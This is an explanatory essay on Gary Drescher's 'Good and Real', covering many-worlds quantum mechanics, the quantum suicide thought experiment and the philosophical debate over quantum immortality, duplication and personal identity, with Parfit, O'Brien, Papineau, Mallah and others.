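# Gary Drescher on quantum suicide, quantum immortality and personal identity

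## The book, branching worlds and the quantum suicide experiment

Gary Drescher is a computer scientist who earned his doctorate at MIT in 1989 and came to philosophy from artificial intelligence. MIT Press published his second book, *Good and Real: Demystifying Paradoxes from Physics to Ethics*, in 2006. Its author note describes him as an independent scholar and a visiting fellow at Tufts University's Center for Cognitive Studies. In the book, he tries to fit consciousness, choice and ethics into a universe that runs mechanically, perhaps even deterministically, on a simple set of laws. According to Penguin Random House's summary, he argues repeatedly that objectivity in these areas looks hopeless only until someone supplies a missing technical piece.

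Quantum mechanics is one of those areas. Drescher adopts the account that the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in the 1950s, now usually called the many-worlds interpretation. On this account the quantum state never collapses, so every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of it. If a measurement decides whether somebody lives or dies, then some branch contains a survivor, however unlikely survival is. The quantum suicide thought experiment starts from this observation, and quantum immortality is the claim that people who believe in many worlds should always expect to find themselves alive.

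### The measurement problem and Everett's answer

The standard textbook form of quantum mechanics, which goes back to John von Neumann, has two laws for how a system changes. A system evolves smoothly and deterministically, following the Schrödinger equation, until it is measured. It then jumps at random into a state with a definite result, which is called "collapse". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Everettian Quantum Mechanics* explains, the theory doesn't define "measurement", so there is no way to tell which law applies when. Observers and their instruments are presumably physical systems too. If so, the smooth law should also govern them, and the jump can never happen.

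Everett, then a graduate student at Princeton, made the point with a story that Eugene Wigner retold a few years later. Observer A measures a particle in a closed room and believes that it has jumped to a definite state. Observer B, outside, describes the whole room, including A, by the smooth law. B calculates a state in which A has no single result, which contradicts A's description. Everett accepted B's description and dropped the collapse.

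What remains is easiest to see in one measurement with two equal outcomes. The spin of a silver atom along a chosen axis can be "up" or "down", and an experimenter can prepare the atom in a superposition of the two:

(1/√2)|up⟩ + (1/√2)|down⟩

The numbers in front are called amplitudes. A competent observer who starts out ready to measure ends up having seen "up" if the atom is up, and having seen "down" if it is down. The Schrödinger equation is linear, which means that it acts on each term of a sum separately and leaves the amplitudes in front alone. So when this observer meets the superposed atom, the result has to be

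(1/√2)|saw up⟩|up⟩ + (1/√2)|saw down⟩|down⟩

In the textbook theory one of these terms now vanishes, but Everett kept both. The observer as a whole has no single result, but she has a definite memory of "up" relative to the atom being up, and of "down" relative to it being down. Everett described his theory as "objectively continuous and causal, while subjectively discontinuous and probabilistic".

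Branching and collapse can predict different results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a measurement, performed on observer and atom together, that would give +1 every time if both terms are still there, but +1 or −1 with equal probability if a collapse had occurred. Nobody can make this measurement on anything the size of a person, because large objects constantly leave traces in their surroundings. Those traces stop the terms from interfering detectably with one another, a process called decoherence.

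Decoherence also explains what a branch is. In *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, the cosmologist Max Tegmark (1997) explains that there is only ever one wavefunction, and that a decoherence calculation shows when two of its terms have become approximately independent, so that they count as separate worlds. A branch is one such term or a bundle of them. Because the definition requires only approximate independence, there need be no exact moment at which one world becomes two. Everett had no second postulate under which the world splits in two at certain magic moments, though Tegmark complains that most physicists have never read Everett and credit him with one.

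Each branch has a weight, also called its measure, which is the square of its amplitude. In the example, each weight is (1/√2)² = 1/2, the probability that the textbook theory assigns to each result. If the observer repeats the measurement on ten fresh atoms, the final state contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 terms, one for every possible sequence of ups and downs, each with a weight of 1/1,024. She has seen between four and six ups in 672 of these terms, and ten ups in only one. As the number of atoms grows, a growing share of the terms contains an observer whose records look like fair coin tosses. Tegmark uses this to explain why a world governed by a deterministic theory should look random to anyone living in it.

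Counting terms gives the right answer here only because the weights are equal. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, each atom would still have two possible results, so a bare count would still favour a half-and-half record, whereas real experiments would show nine to one. The probabilities must therefore depend on the weights, and this needs justification. An article in CERN Courier says only that once interference between large-scale states is out of reach, "nothing formally prevents us" from treating squared amplitudes like probabilities. That hardly explains what there is to be uncertain about if every result is going to occur.

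One reply, which Tegmark takes from the physicist Lev Vaidman, is to let the observer sleep through the measurement while somebody moves her bed into one of two identical rooms, depending on the result. On waking, each of her successors knows everything about the quantum state but not which room she is in, so she can sensibly assign each room a probability of fifty per cent. This gives probability a meaning in a deterministic world, but it relies on somebody waking up in each room.

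### Drescher's simplified quantum world

Drescher defends Everett in the book's fourth chapter, "Quantum Certainty", which starts on page 123 and runs to more than fifty pages. The defence originated long before the book, in *Demystifying Quantum Mechanics*, an MIT memo of December 1988. There Drescher defined an artificial universe with deterministic laws and purely local interactions, a much-simplified version of Everett's model, and showed that quantum uncertainty nonetheless appears in it. A journal version followed in *Complex Systems*, when Drescher was at Thinking Machines, a supercomputer company. The book likewise gives general readers a reduced formalism instead of the full mathematics.

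Drescher set out to reproduce a trade-off in which superposed states interfere with each other only to the extent that no observation distinguishes between them. A standard two-path experiment shows why this doesn't require a particle to know when somebody is looking, though the description can make it sound that way.

A particle enters a device that sends it along path A and path B with amplitude 1/√2 each. A second device recombines the paths and leads to two exits, X and Y. From path A, the amplitude for each exit is 1/√2. From path B, it is 1/√2 for X and −1/√2 for Y. Multiplying the amplitudes along each route gives 1/2 for reaching X by A and 1/2 for reaching X by B, which add up to 1. For Y, the contributions are 1/2 and −1/2, which cancel, so the particle always leaves by X.

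If something beside the paths records which one the particle took, the interference disappears. "Particle at X, record shows A" and "particle at X, record shows B" are different configurations of the world, and amplitudes add only when they belong to the same configuration. There are now four configurations, each with an amplitude of plus or minus 1/2 and a weight of 1/4, so the particle leaves by X half the time and by Y half the time. A single displaced molecule can serve as the record, even if no one ever looks at it.

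That last point matters a good deal to Drescher. The philosopher Tom Clark, who reviewed *Good and Real* in July 2006, contrasts the chapter with the popular idea that a conscious observer creates reality by collapsing the wavefunction. Clark's review appeared on a site that promotes naturalism, and he acknowledges that Drescher counts himself an ally. If minds caused collapse, consciousness would be a basic ingredient of physics, which would conflict with Drescher's second chapter. On Clark's account, Drescher explains consciousness there as what happens when a system that represents the world starts to represent its own acts of representing, which a sufficiently complex machine could do. His third chapter treats past, present and future as equally real, with no moving "now". A state that evolves by one fixed law fits that picture more easily than random jumps at the moment of measurement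 would.

The later chapters, on choice, depend on determinism less obviously. Drescher wants to show that people make genuine choices even if the outcome was settled long ago. "Both choice making and motor spinning are particular kinds of mechanical processes," he writes in a passage that Clark quotes, and nobody thinks that predetermined motion keeps a motor from exerting force. The argument would still hold if physics turned out to contain some randomness, but Drescher deliberately addresses determinism because it is the hard case for his view.

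The artificial universe is a possibility proof. Its physics is neither random nor dependent on minds, yet quantum experiments look the same there as in our world, so their apparent randomness doesn't show that nature must be random or must involve minds. The example cannot by itself establish that our world is like that. Determinism alone doesn't pick out Everett either, because David Bohm's theory is also deterministic and keeps a single outcome for each measurement, though it adds particle positions to the quantum state and lets distant particles influence one another instantly. The case for Everett therefore also has to rest on economy, on taking the Schrödinger equation as it stands and adding nothing. Blackshaw and Franklin (2026), in an encyclopedia chapter on the interpretation, note that its modern version is committed to a branching multiverse, which still puts many people off.

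### The quantum suicide experiment

That commitment has an especially strange consequence for an observer whose life depends on the result. The physicist Euan Squires described such a case in 1986. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in 1987, and the mathematician Bruno Marchal, in 1988, independently published versions. Tegmark's version, which circulated as a preprint in 1997 and appeared in print in 1998, became the best known. Everett wrote nothing on the subject, and his biographers disagree about what he thought. Eugene Shikhovtsev reports that Everett firmly believed his theory guaranteed him immortality. Peter Byrne reports that Everett discussed quantum suicide privately but doubts that he believed in such a guarantee.

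It is a thought experiment, a way of testing what a theory implies, and nobody's advice. Take the atom from before, with its two equal outcomes, and stipulate that the experimenter lives if the result is "up" and dies at once if it is "down". The state after one round is

(1/√2)|up⟩|alive⟩ + (1/√2)|down⟩|dead⟩

After one round, the branch in which she is alive has weight 1/2, and each further round halves that weight. After ten rounds, the branches in which she has died have a total weight of 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/1,024, or 1,023/1,024. The one branch in which she is alive has the remaining 1/1,024, just under 0.1 per cent. Its sequence of ten ups is the same one that occurred among the harmless measurements.

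Believers in collapse and believers in many worlds agree on the fraction 1/1,024 but disagree about what it describes. With collapse, it is the chance that anyone survives. Without collapse, there is certainly a survivor, and 1/1,024 is the weight of her branch. Tegmark argued in 1997 that she could therefore use the experiment to test the theories. Under many worlds, she would be certain to perceive herself surviving all ten rounds. Under collapse, her chance of surviving them would be only 1/1,024, so if she found herself alive, she could reject collapse with about 99.9% confidence. Tegmark has since abandoned the view that she should expect better than the ordinary odds.

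Even if the 1997 argument is right, the experimenter could not convince anyone else. An assistant watching the experiment will see her die in branches that carry almost all the weight. In the single branch where he sees her live, he has seen an outcome that had a probability of 1/1,024 under both theories, so he has learned nothing about which is true. Tegmark compared her to a physicist who learns the answer to a great question from a genie on condition that she never tell anyone.

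In *Our Mathematical Universe* (2014), Tegmark set out three conditions that the scenario must meet. First, a quantum event must decide the result, since a process already fixed by ordinary causes might come out the same way in nearly every branch. Second, death must come before the experimenter can become aware of the result. Otherwise one of her successors lives long enough to learn that she has lost, and survival is no longer all she could notice. Third, a losing result must be virtually certain to kill her, because if injury is possible, some of the branches with a conscious successor contain a badly injured one. Most real deaths fail these conditions. Dying is usually gradual, with many intermediate states of fading awareness, so an argument about the idealised case does not apply to illness or old age without further premises.

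O'Brien (2025), in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, idealises further by considering only cases with no delay between the branching and the observer's awareness of her fate. One example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space to a lower energy that would destroy everything in its path without warning. Without a delay, there is no interval like the one in which Vaidman's sleeper wakes and wonders which room she is in. Several recent attempts to explain probability in many worlds depend on such an interval, after the measurement and before anyone has seen the result.

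### Three claims about survival

Discussions of quantum suicide often run together three claims that differ in kind.

The existence claim is that after the experiment, some branch contains a living successor who continues the experimenter's memories and character. This is mostly a claim about physics. If the many-worlds interpretation is correct, it holds whenever the surviving branch has any weight, whether one half or one part in a trillion.

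According to the expectation claim, she should be certain beforehand that she will find herself alive. Tegmark inferred this from the existence claim in 1997, arguing that exactly one observer has perceptions both before and after the event, so she will perceive survival with "100% certainty". Quantum immortality extends the same claim to every danger a person might face. Those who accept it are immortalists, and those who accept many worlds but reject it are mortalists. A mortalist can agree that nobody experiences being dead and still hold that, before ten rounds, the experimenter should expect death to the degree 1,023/1,024.

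The harmlessness claim is that the gamble does her no harm, so she would have no reason to refuse it if someone offered her a prize for surviving. This is a claim about value, and it requires a premise about what she has reason to care about, for instance that only the futures she will experience matter to her. A convinced immortalist could reject that premise, if only because her family and friends have lost her in branches with all but 1/1,024 of the weight.

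## What "Good and Real" says about persons, copies and survival

It is hard to establish which of these claims Drescher accepts. Clark, who goes through the book's main arguments, doesn't mention quantum suicide, immortality or copied people. Neither does the publisher's summary, and none of the eight chapter titles refers to them. These sources don't justify attributing to Drescher an argument for or against quantum immortality. But he does defend theories of consciousness and time that together settle much of what happens to a person when a machine copies her, and the rest depends on what she has reason to care about.

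### Consciousness as recording and replay

Drescher presents his theory of consciousness in chapter 2 (from page 35). He calls its central mechanism the Cartesian Camcorder. The name echoes the "Cartesian theatre", Daniel Dennett's label for the mistaken idea that an inner viewer in the brain watches everything come together. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Gary Drescher, July 18, 2016* (2016) describes the idea briefly, in notes the grant-maker took while investigating which kinds of being deserve moral concern.

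A sensation or a thought is unconscious at the moment it occurs. An internal memory system records it, and other parts of the mind then play the recording back and "watch" it, either at once or later. Being conscious of the event consists in this watching. The system can record the watching too, much as people can film themselves watching a film. The recordings are more abstract than raw sense data. They describe the event using concepts the person already has, including how it relates to her and to the things around her.

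The theory also explains why thoughts seem inherently conscious. The only way to check whether a thought is conscious is to look at it, and looking at it makes it conscious, just as a refrigerator light is on whenever someone opens the door to check.

To explain the felt quality of a sensation, such as the redness of red, Drescher borrows an idea from the programming language Lisp. A "gensym" is a symbol with "no parts or properties" that a Lisp program can discern, apart from its unique identity (p. 81). The program may be able to tell only whether two variables point to the same gensym. Drescher suggests that the brain passes sensations to the Camcorder in a similar way, so that a person knows red differs from green but can't say what the difference is. An outside observer could in principle find out by studying the person's neurons.

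Neither mechanism includes anything that an exact physical copy would lack. The recorder, its recordings and the process that compares sensations are all arrangements of matter, so a machine that reproduced the arrangement would reproduce them too. This is an inference from Drescher's theory; neither Clark nor Open Philanthropy reports him drawing it. The inference depends only on his general claim that consciousness is mechanical, not on the details of his theory, which are tentative. In the 2016 conversation, he described his intuitions about which algorithms produce experience as pre-theoretical, and he doubted that neuroscience and artificial intelligence had advanced far enough for a compelling model.

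### Time without a moving self

In chapter 3, from page 91, Drescher denies that there is a moving "now". He must then explain why time seems to flow, and why people only see events unfold forwards when the basic laws of physics specify no direction. He offers explanations of both, though Clark warns that they are demanding.

Clark doesn't say whether Drescher applies this to personal identity, but if nothing moves through time, it follows fairly directly that no self does. A woman on Tuesday is connected to Monday's woman because Monday's events caused her present state and her Camcorder holds recordings of them, not because something inside her travelled forward from Monday. She has no recordings of Wednesday, which may be much of why Wednesday seems not to have happened yet.

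On Drescher's view, there are only people at various times, with various memories, and the causal connections between them. Some familiar questions about survival therefore look badly posed, such as "Where will I go?", which assumes a self that travels between them.

### A person and her copy

Suppose a machine scans a sleeping woman and builds an exact duplicate of her in the next room. Before either wakes, someone painlessly destroys one of the two. Did the woman survive?

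Drescher's commitments lead to an answer in four steps, of which he is on record for only the first:

1. Consciousness is a particular kind of mechanical process.
2. An exact duplicate in the same conditions undergoes the same process, so both sleepers would wake as conscious people who remember Monday.
3. No moving self passes from Monday's woman into one of the sleepers and misses the other.
4. Once someone has listed the two sleepers, their memories and how each came to have them, there is no further fact about which of them she "really" became.

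It follows that somebody wakes on Tuesday who remembers Monday and carries on the woman's plans. If the machine's operators lost track of which sleeper was which, the survivor couldn't find out by introspection which one she was, because her memories would be the same either way. The two sleepers do differ in history, since one has the old body and the other a new one, but the four steps don't establish whether that difference matters.

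Timing makes a large difference. If both women are awake for an hour before one dies, nobody will remember what the dead woman experienced in that hour. By then they are two people with separate thoughts, and destroying either of them ends a conscious life, even though someone very like her lives on next door.

The Camcorder makes the boundary between these two cases less clear. On Drescher's account, an event becomes conscious only on playback, which may come later. If a woman's brain registered and even recorded an event, but she died before playback, she would never have been conscious of it. Tegmark requires that death in the quantum experiment come before the experimenter becomes aware of the result. If Drescher is right, she could meet that condition by dying after the signal reached her brain but before playback.

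Even so, the destruction may be harmful. Drescher distinguishes systems that simply react to situations, as a thermostat does, from "prediction-value" systems, which predict the results of possible actions and choose the action whose results they value most. People are largely prediction-value systems. Such a system can value outcomes it will never experience, as people do when they buy life insurance. So if a woman wants both sleepers to wake, the destruction frustrates her preference, whether or not anyone feels anything.

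Drescher's remarks about pain suggest that he would hesitate to call her mistaken in wanting that. According to Open Philanthropy, he thinks people are hard-wired to avoid certain sensations and then mistake this tendency for a property of the sensation, whereas many philosophers think people avoid pain because they recognise that it is intrinsically undesirable. He points to pain asymbolia, a condition in which patients apparently receive normal pain signals but have no drive to escape them. Special concern for one's own future could be hard-wired in the same way. If it is, it evolved in a world without duplicating machines, and there may be no correct answer about how it should extend to two successors.

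Drescher's ethics gives a firmer result, at least where both copies can act. He argues that an agent can rationally act for the sake of something her action doesn't cause, if the action and that outcome are linked in the right way. He calls this link a subjunctive means-end relation and uses it to defend cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two agents does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate.

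The copying case becomes such a dilemma if both women wake in identical rooms and read identical offers of a large sum of money, on condition that the woman next door dies. They are duplicates with the same information, so in a deterministic world they will give the same answer. If either were to accept, the other would too, and both would die, although each may be tempted to think that her acceptance would kill only the other. Each therefore has a selfish reason to refuse, even though neither can influence the other.

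Clark admits that the argument for such links did not become intuitive to him on a first pass. The argument weakens as the two women's experiences diverge, and it does not protect a copy who is still asleep and has no choice to make. Drescher's views on moral status draw heavily on this kind of reciprocity, which he discusses in chapter 7. On that approach, consciousness as people usually conceive of it might or might not be necessary for moral status, so showing that a copy is conscious would not automatically settle what anybody owes her.

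### Parfit on survival without identity

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known treatment of such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he argued that a person can have everything that matters in survival without being identical to anybody who exists later. *The unimportance of identity* (1995), also by Parfit, opens with a machine called the Teletransporter, which destroys a traveller's body on Earth while recording the exact state of every cell. Another machine then builds a perfect copy on Mars out of new matter. Some people regard this as the fastest way to travel, while others think that the person on Mars is a mere replica and that using the machine would be a terrible mistake.

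Suppose the machine now makes two replicas. They go on to live separate lives, so they are two people, and the traveller can't be identical to both. Neither has a better claim to be her, so picking one would be arbitrary. She is therefore identical to neither. Yet her relation to each replica is the same as if the machine had made only that one. Pomona College's lecture notes *Parfit’s Teletransporter* quote Parfit's question: "How can a double success be a failure?" He answers that it isn't one. The traveller has what matters twice over, and there is nothing more to find out about which replica she will be.

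Parfit holds that what matters is psychological continuity, the overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character that links a person to her successors. Weber explains that someone who divides into two people therefore has reason to be concerned for both in the special way people are normally concerned for themselves.

Parfit's Branch-Line Case comes closest to the woman and her duplicate. The scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth but damages his heart, so he will die within days while his replica lives on. Parfit thinks the traveller needn't be sad about this. The philosopher Rupert Read, who calls this conclusion radical, describes it as the view that what will happen is "just as good as his surviving". Moore and Gottlieb, in *Never forget where you came from*, take the general lesson to be that a copy of me may not be me, yet I can have just as much reason for special concern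 about him.

Parfit defends this with a comparison to sleeping pills that erase the memory of the time just before sleep. A person who has taken one and is still awake knows that whoever wakes in the morning will remember her life up to about the time she took the pill, but not her present thoughts. Hardly anyone thinks of taking the pill as dying, and the doomed traveller is in much the same position towards his replica.

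The comparison has an obvious weakness because the person who took the pill wakes up with the same brain. Parfit doesn't think this matters, but Drescher could consistently disagree, since someone can believe that consciousness is mechanical and that time doesn't flow, and still care about the continued life of one particular body. Both men seem to start from the view that there is no soul or other further fact that could settle which copy is the original person. But nothing in Clark's review or Open Philanthropy's notes shows that Drescher accepts Parfit's view of what matters.

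They differ more clearly over self-interest. Parfit uses the unimportance of identity to weaken it, arguing that if the boundary between my future self and other people is less deep than I thought, I have less reason to favour myself. Drescher, as Clark reads him, derives ethics from enlightened self-interest by showing that even agents who cared only about themselves would cooperate if they were sufficiently clear-sighted.

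### From copies to branches

Like the copying machine, a quantum measurement with two outcomes leaves two successors who remember the same life up to the measurement, and nothing in Drescher's picture makes one of them the real continuation. But because branching has no exact moment, at some instants there is no exact number of successors. This is hard to accept for anyone who thinks that questions of identity must always have a definite answer. Parfit had already used the Combined Spectrum to argue that they need not have one. He imagined surgeons replacing more and more of a person's cells until she was entirely somebody else, and he denied that there had to be a sharp line somewhere along the way.

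Duplication and quantum suicide differ in what is left after a death. If a machine makes a duplicate of a woman and somebody destroys one of the two before she wakes, one woman is left, as there was at the start. But each round of quantum suicide halves the weight of the branches in which the experimenter is alive. A person could therefore be untroubled by the destruction of a sleeping duplicate and still object to quantum suicide.

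Drescher's account of time does undermine one common argument for immortality. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* says that immortalists expect to survive because they think one can only ever be on a branch where one is alive. It is easy to picture this as a self that moves through time and, when the branches split, has to enter the one where it lives. If no self moves through time, nothing enters either branch. The experimenter exists before the split and has a living successor in one branch but not in the other.

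This doesn't refute the immortalists, because they can restate their position without the traveller. They can say that expecting an experience just means having a successor who will have it, and that the dead have no experiences to expect. Drescher's commitments are compatible with that definition of expectation but give no reason to adopt it.

They do remove one excuse for taking the gamble, that the decision makes no difference because all the branches exist anyway. Chapter 5 argues at length against this sort of fatalism. On page 192, Drescher describes choosing as working out what each possible action would lead to and picking one "according to a preference about what would be the case". Playing one round would halve the experimenter's weight, while refusing would expose her only to the ordinary risks of the day. The laws of physics may have settled long ago what she does, but she can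 still compare the two options and prefer to refuse.

As one reader understood the final chapter (from page 321), Drescher argues that the concept of existence is not useful and that other possible universes are as real as this one. If so, everybody who dies has a surviving counterpart in some possible universe, with the same memories up to that point, whether or not Everett was right about quantum mechanics. An immortalist whose argument requires only that such a survivor exists would then have to expect to survive an ordinary coin toss as confidently as a quantum one, and Tegmark's conditions about quantum events would be irrelevant.

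## Should a believer in many worlds expect to survive?

For a single round of the experiment, the immortalist argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Every possible outcome of the quantum event occurs in some branch.
2. In one of those branches, the experimenter has a living successor who continues her memories and character.
3. Nobody experiences being dead.
4. What a person should expect for herself depends only on what her successors will experience.
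5. So the experimenter should be certain that she will survive.

Informal versions often leave out the fourth premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. The other three establish only that somebody will survive and that nobody will notice having died, and mortalists accept both.

O'Brien's *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, which the philosophy journal *Synthese* accepted in 2025, counts Tegmark as an immortalist because of his 1997 argument. The mortalists it discusses are the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosophers David Papineau and David Wallace. Tegmark and these mortalists all take many worlds seriously, so they disagree mainly about the fourth premise, although there are objections to the other premises too.

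### Branches and successors

Anyone who doubts that every outcome occurs rejects many worlds and can ignore the rest of the argument. An immortalist might appeal to many-minds theories, which are versions of Everett's idea in which conscious minds pick out branches from the quantum state. If a branch exists only where somebody experiences it, a result that leaves nobody conscious produces no branch, so the experimenter has no bad future to weigh against the good one.

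In *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat* (2003), Papineau points out that if branching depends on minds, bystanders would be enough to make the fatal branch real, but an action that would probably destroy all sentient life would look safe. Most Everettians avoid this problem by defining branches through decoherence, which doesn't involve minds. Drescher's model also rules out mind-dependent branching, since its outcomes separate without any observer.

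One objection to the premise about successors is that the survivor is somebody else. Carroll compares a person's future selves to identical twins, who are two distinct people although they came from one cell. But if psychological continuity is what matters, as Parfit held, the survivor has everything the experimenter could want in a successor. Turchin (2018), in *Forever and Again*, adds that the survivor also meets the stricter test of being causally continuous with the experimenter, which an exact duplicate in a remote region of an infinite universe would not.

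### The experience of being dead

Barring an afterlife, nobody experiences being dead. Critics mostly object that treating this as a reason to expect survival would prove too much. In Literary Hub's *If You Existed in Multiple Universes, How Would You Act*, an extract from his 2019 book *Something Deeply Hidden*, Carroll asks whether people in a single universe would mind dying instantly and without warning. They would never know about it, yet most would object, because they care now about the life ahead of them. Papineau can likewise want his secret garden to flourish after his death, even if no conscious being will ever enjoy it. According to O'Brien, Wallace argues that if the impossibility of experiencing oblivion were enough, we shouldn't expect death in a classical world either.

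O'Brien replies that these comparisons leave out the successor. The chain of memories and intentions that would end with a person's death in a single world continues in a branching one, where the fatal branch represents only "a failure to fission". An immortalist can therefore consistently treat the two worlds differently. This doesn't answer Carroll's point about preferences, because a woman who wants a long life in every branch still loses something if she dies early in one.

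### Whether to renormalise

Suppose that ordinary life is worth 100 to the experimenter, life with a prize is worth 110, and death is worth 0. If she refuses to play, she keeps 100. If she plays one round with equal branch weights and counts every branch, she gets

½ × 110 + ½ × 0 = 55

and should refuse. If she counts only the branches with a survivor, she gets

(½ × 110) ÷ ½ = 110

and should play. Both calculations use the same physics, the same weights and the same values. They differ only in the division by ½, which rescales the surviving weight so that it counts as 1. This rescaling is called renormalisation, and the dispute is over whether she may do it before the event.

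The result doesn't depend on valuing death at 0. If she adds 50 to every value, counting all branches gives 105 for playing and 150 for refusing, still a gap of 45. If death were worth −1,000, the survivors-only figure would still be 110, because O'Brien's immortalist discards the fatal branch rather than valuing it at 0. The two ways of counting differ more with repetition, since ten rounds for the same prize are worth about 0.11 if all branches count and still 110 if only survivors do.

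The philosopher Peter Lewis defended the rescaling in 2000. In the passage that Papineau quotes, he says that the usual probabilities apply when an observer has a successor for every outcome. If she has successors for only some outcomes, the probabilities of those outcomes "need to be renormalized until they sum to one". *Quantum Immortality and Non-Classical Logic* (2020) takes the same position and rejects calculating subjective probabilities over a set of worlds when only some of them contain a subject.

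Papineau calls this premature renormalisation. The survivor can be certain afterwards that she survived, just as a gambler can be certain of a result she has seen. But she has to decide beforehand, when survival has a probability of one half relative to her branch, and Papineau sees no reason to apply her later certainty to that decision. Saunders (2021), in *The Everett Interpretation*, supports this further by identifying branch weights with objective chances. Philosophers generally accept that one's confidence in an event should match its known chance, a rule called the Principal Principle. *Is Quantum Suicide Painless?* (2004) defends the rule for this very experiment and attributes its apparent failure to ill-defined terms.

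O'Brien answers that in many worlds no outcome has an objective probability of happening, because they all happen. Outcomes have only weights, and the two sides disagree about how those weights should guide expectation. He distinguishes the question "What should I expect to happen?", which concerns every branch, from "In which futures should I expect to find myself?", which concerns only branches that contain a successor. Similarly, somebody wondering what home she could give a child considers only futures in which the child exists.

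The comparison shows that the second question makes sense but doesn't help with the decision. A woman can't decide whether to have a child by considering only the futures in which she has one. Likewise, even if the experimenter agrees that all her successors will be alive, she still has to consider the fatal branch when deciding whether to play.

In *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, Mallah (2009) argues against rescaling on physical grounds. He treats each branch as containing an amount of consciousness proportional to its weight, so one round halves the total. The total could stay constant only if the surviving branch gained what the other lost, but nothing that happens in one branch physically affects another.

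Mallah also imagines a version in which the losing result kills over several minutes. Everyone would recognise that version as a disaster, but once it was over, the survivors would be in the same state as if the deaths had been instant. An immortalist can reply that people know they are dying only in the slow version. The example will therefore persuade mainly those who already care about the total amount of conscious life. Mallah admits that no set of preferences is correct or incorrect, but he reports that every advocate of quantum suicide he had discussed the matter with turned out to want more conscious life and had not realised that the gamble would reduce it.

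Turchin describes the same divide as caring about worlds versus caring about experiences. A mother who needs money for her child's treatment would gain nothing by staking her life on a one-in-ten lottery, since the child would have neither treatment nor mother in nine-tenths of the worlds. O'Brien accepts this and restricts the immortalist rule to value from personal experience. If an immortalist follows the restricted rule and values her family's loss in the fatal branch at 20, playing is worth 110 − ½ × 20 = 100 to her, the same as refusing.

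### The costs of being a mortalist

O'Brien's main target is what he calls the austere Everettian, who believes in the quantum state and as little else as possible. The physicist David Deutsch and, later, Wallace used axioms about rational preference to derive the rule of weighing outcomes by squared amplitude. Saunders calls the result "little short of a philosophical sensation". But according to *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, it cannot settle this dispute, because it assumes which outcomes an agent has to value. O'Brien notes that Wallace himself does not claim to have a conclusive argument against the immortalist.

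O'Brien thinks a mortalist who wants one has two options, both with drawbacks. She can add an axiom that rational people care about branches in which they don't exist, but this looks like a brute fact about value. Or she can adopt David Lewis's account of persons, on which two people shared one life until the event, and one of them then dies. The experimenter doesn't know which one she is, so her fifty per cent reflects ordinary ignorance. O'Brien objects that this requires a hidden fact about identity, beyond all the physical and psychological facts.

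The second consequence may be easier to accept than O'Brien suggests. Saunders treats a person as a whole history extended through time. Two such histories differ in what happens later, so no hidden essence is needed to distinguish them, although the experimenter can't tell beforehand which is hers. The first consequence is also a problem for immortalists. They claim that a person *should* expect to survive, and if no fact settles what she should expect, that claim isn't true either.

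O'Brien concedes that the question may have no objective answer and turns to psychology. He imagines a future that runs on cheap fusion reactors. The reactors have been running for over twenty years when a well-confirmed theory implies that they should have triggered vacuum decay within minutes. People are terrified at first, but the fear fades, and their children grow up as immortalists. O'Brien concludes that immortalism is the easier view to live with.

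That may well be so, but the story follows only survivors. People in a single world who had been extremely lucky for twenty years would grow calm too. O'Brien anticipates the charge of bias and treats the survivors' calm as a revealed preference, but that doesn't show whether they are right about the next five minutes.

### Ten survivals as evidence

Whether survival would confirm many worlds is a separate matter. Suppose the experimenter starts with even odds between many worlds and collapse, and then survives ten rounds. Collapse gave this a probability of 1/1,024. If many worlds made it certain, Bayes' rule gives many worlds a new probability of

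(0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/1,024) = 1,024/1,025 ≈ 0.999

If survival had a probability of 1/1,024 on both views, the factors would cancel and the probability of many worlds would stay at 0.5. The result also depends on the starting odds. On Tegmark's assumptions, someone who had given many worlds one chance in a million would raise it only to about one in a thousand, so Tegmark's 99.9% confidence against collapse isn't the probability that collapse is false.

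The right calculation depends on what the survivor has learned. Many worlds guaranteed that there would be a survivor. According to O'Brien, Papineau (2004), in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, holds that she also learns that *she* is the survivor, which was no more likely under many worlds than under collapse. O'Brien replies that after the event "I" can't refer to anyone else, so "I am the survivor" adds nothing. After a harmless measurement, by contrast, "I saw 'up'" does add information, because the speaker could have been the one who saw "down".

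This contrast matters a great deal to the immortalist. Without it, every experimental record would confirm many worlds, because some observer was bound to obtain it. Turchin cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that science becomes impossible if we explain observations away like that.

O'Brien also finds a problem with Papineau's position. Some people explain why the constants of physics seem finely tuned for life by supposing that there are many universes with different constants, and that observers can see only a habitable one. The philosopher Roger White objects that many universes make it more likely that *some* universe permits life, but not that *this* one does. Papineau's argument has the same form as White's objection, yet Papineau, Carroll and Wallace have all shown sympathy for the many-universe explanation. They could answer that the experimenter, unlike observers in a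 finely tuned universe, existed before the test and could work out her chances in advance. O'Brien thinks this answer again relies on a hidden fact about identity.

Mallah reaches Papineau's conclusion by counting people. If 200 people out of ten billion play one round, about 100 survive whether there is one world or many, so being one of them is no evidence for either theory. Turchin replies that a longer series is different. In a single world, a group of 200 players would have a survivor after twenty rounds only about once in 5,000 attempts, so finding one would suggest a much larger reality. Mallah allows a similar exception for someone who was the only observer ever to exist. Even then, her evidence for many worlds would not be evidence for immortality. Mallah adds that she would have no reason to play again, because another round would halve her measure just as the earlier ones did.

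### Deaths that take time

Even while he still defended the experiment, Tegmark doubted that the argument extended to old age, because most real deaths are gradual. In a comment that Mallah reproduces, he said that if the argument covered every kind of death, he should expect to become the oldest person on the planet. He expected instead that his brain cells would gradually give out and that he would feel less and less aware, so that death itself would be an anticlimax.

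This causes serious trouble for renormalisation. Suppose that over the next hour a dying patient becomes slightly less aware in branches with a weight of 0.999 and recovers in the remaining 0.001, and that only those who recover in that hour will be alive tomorrow. Both sets of branches contain a conscious successor an hour from now, so rescaling changes nothing, and she should give recovery within the hour a probability of 0.1 per cent. But if she applies the same rule to tomorrow, she should be certain that she will have recovered within that hour, which is inconsistent with the first answer.

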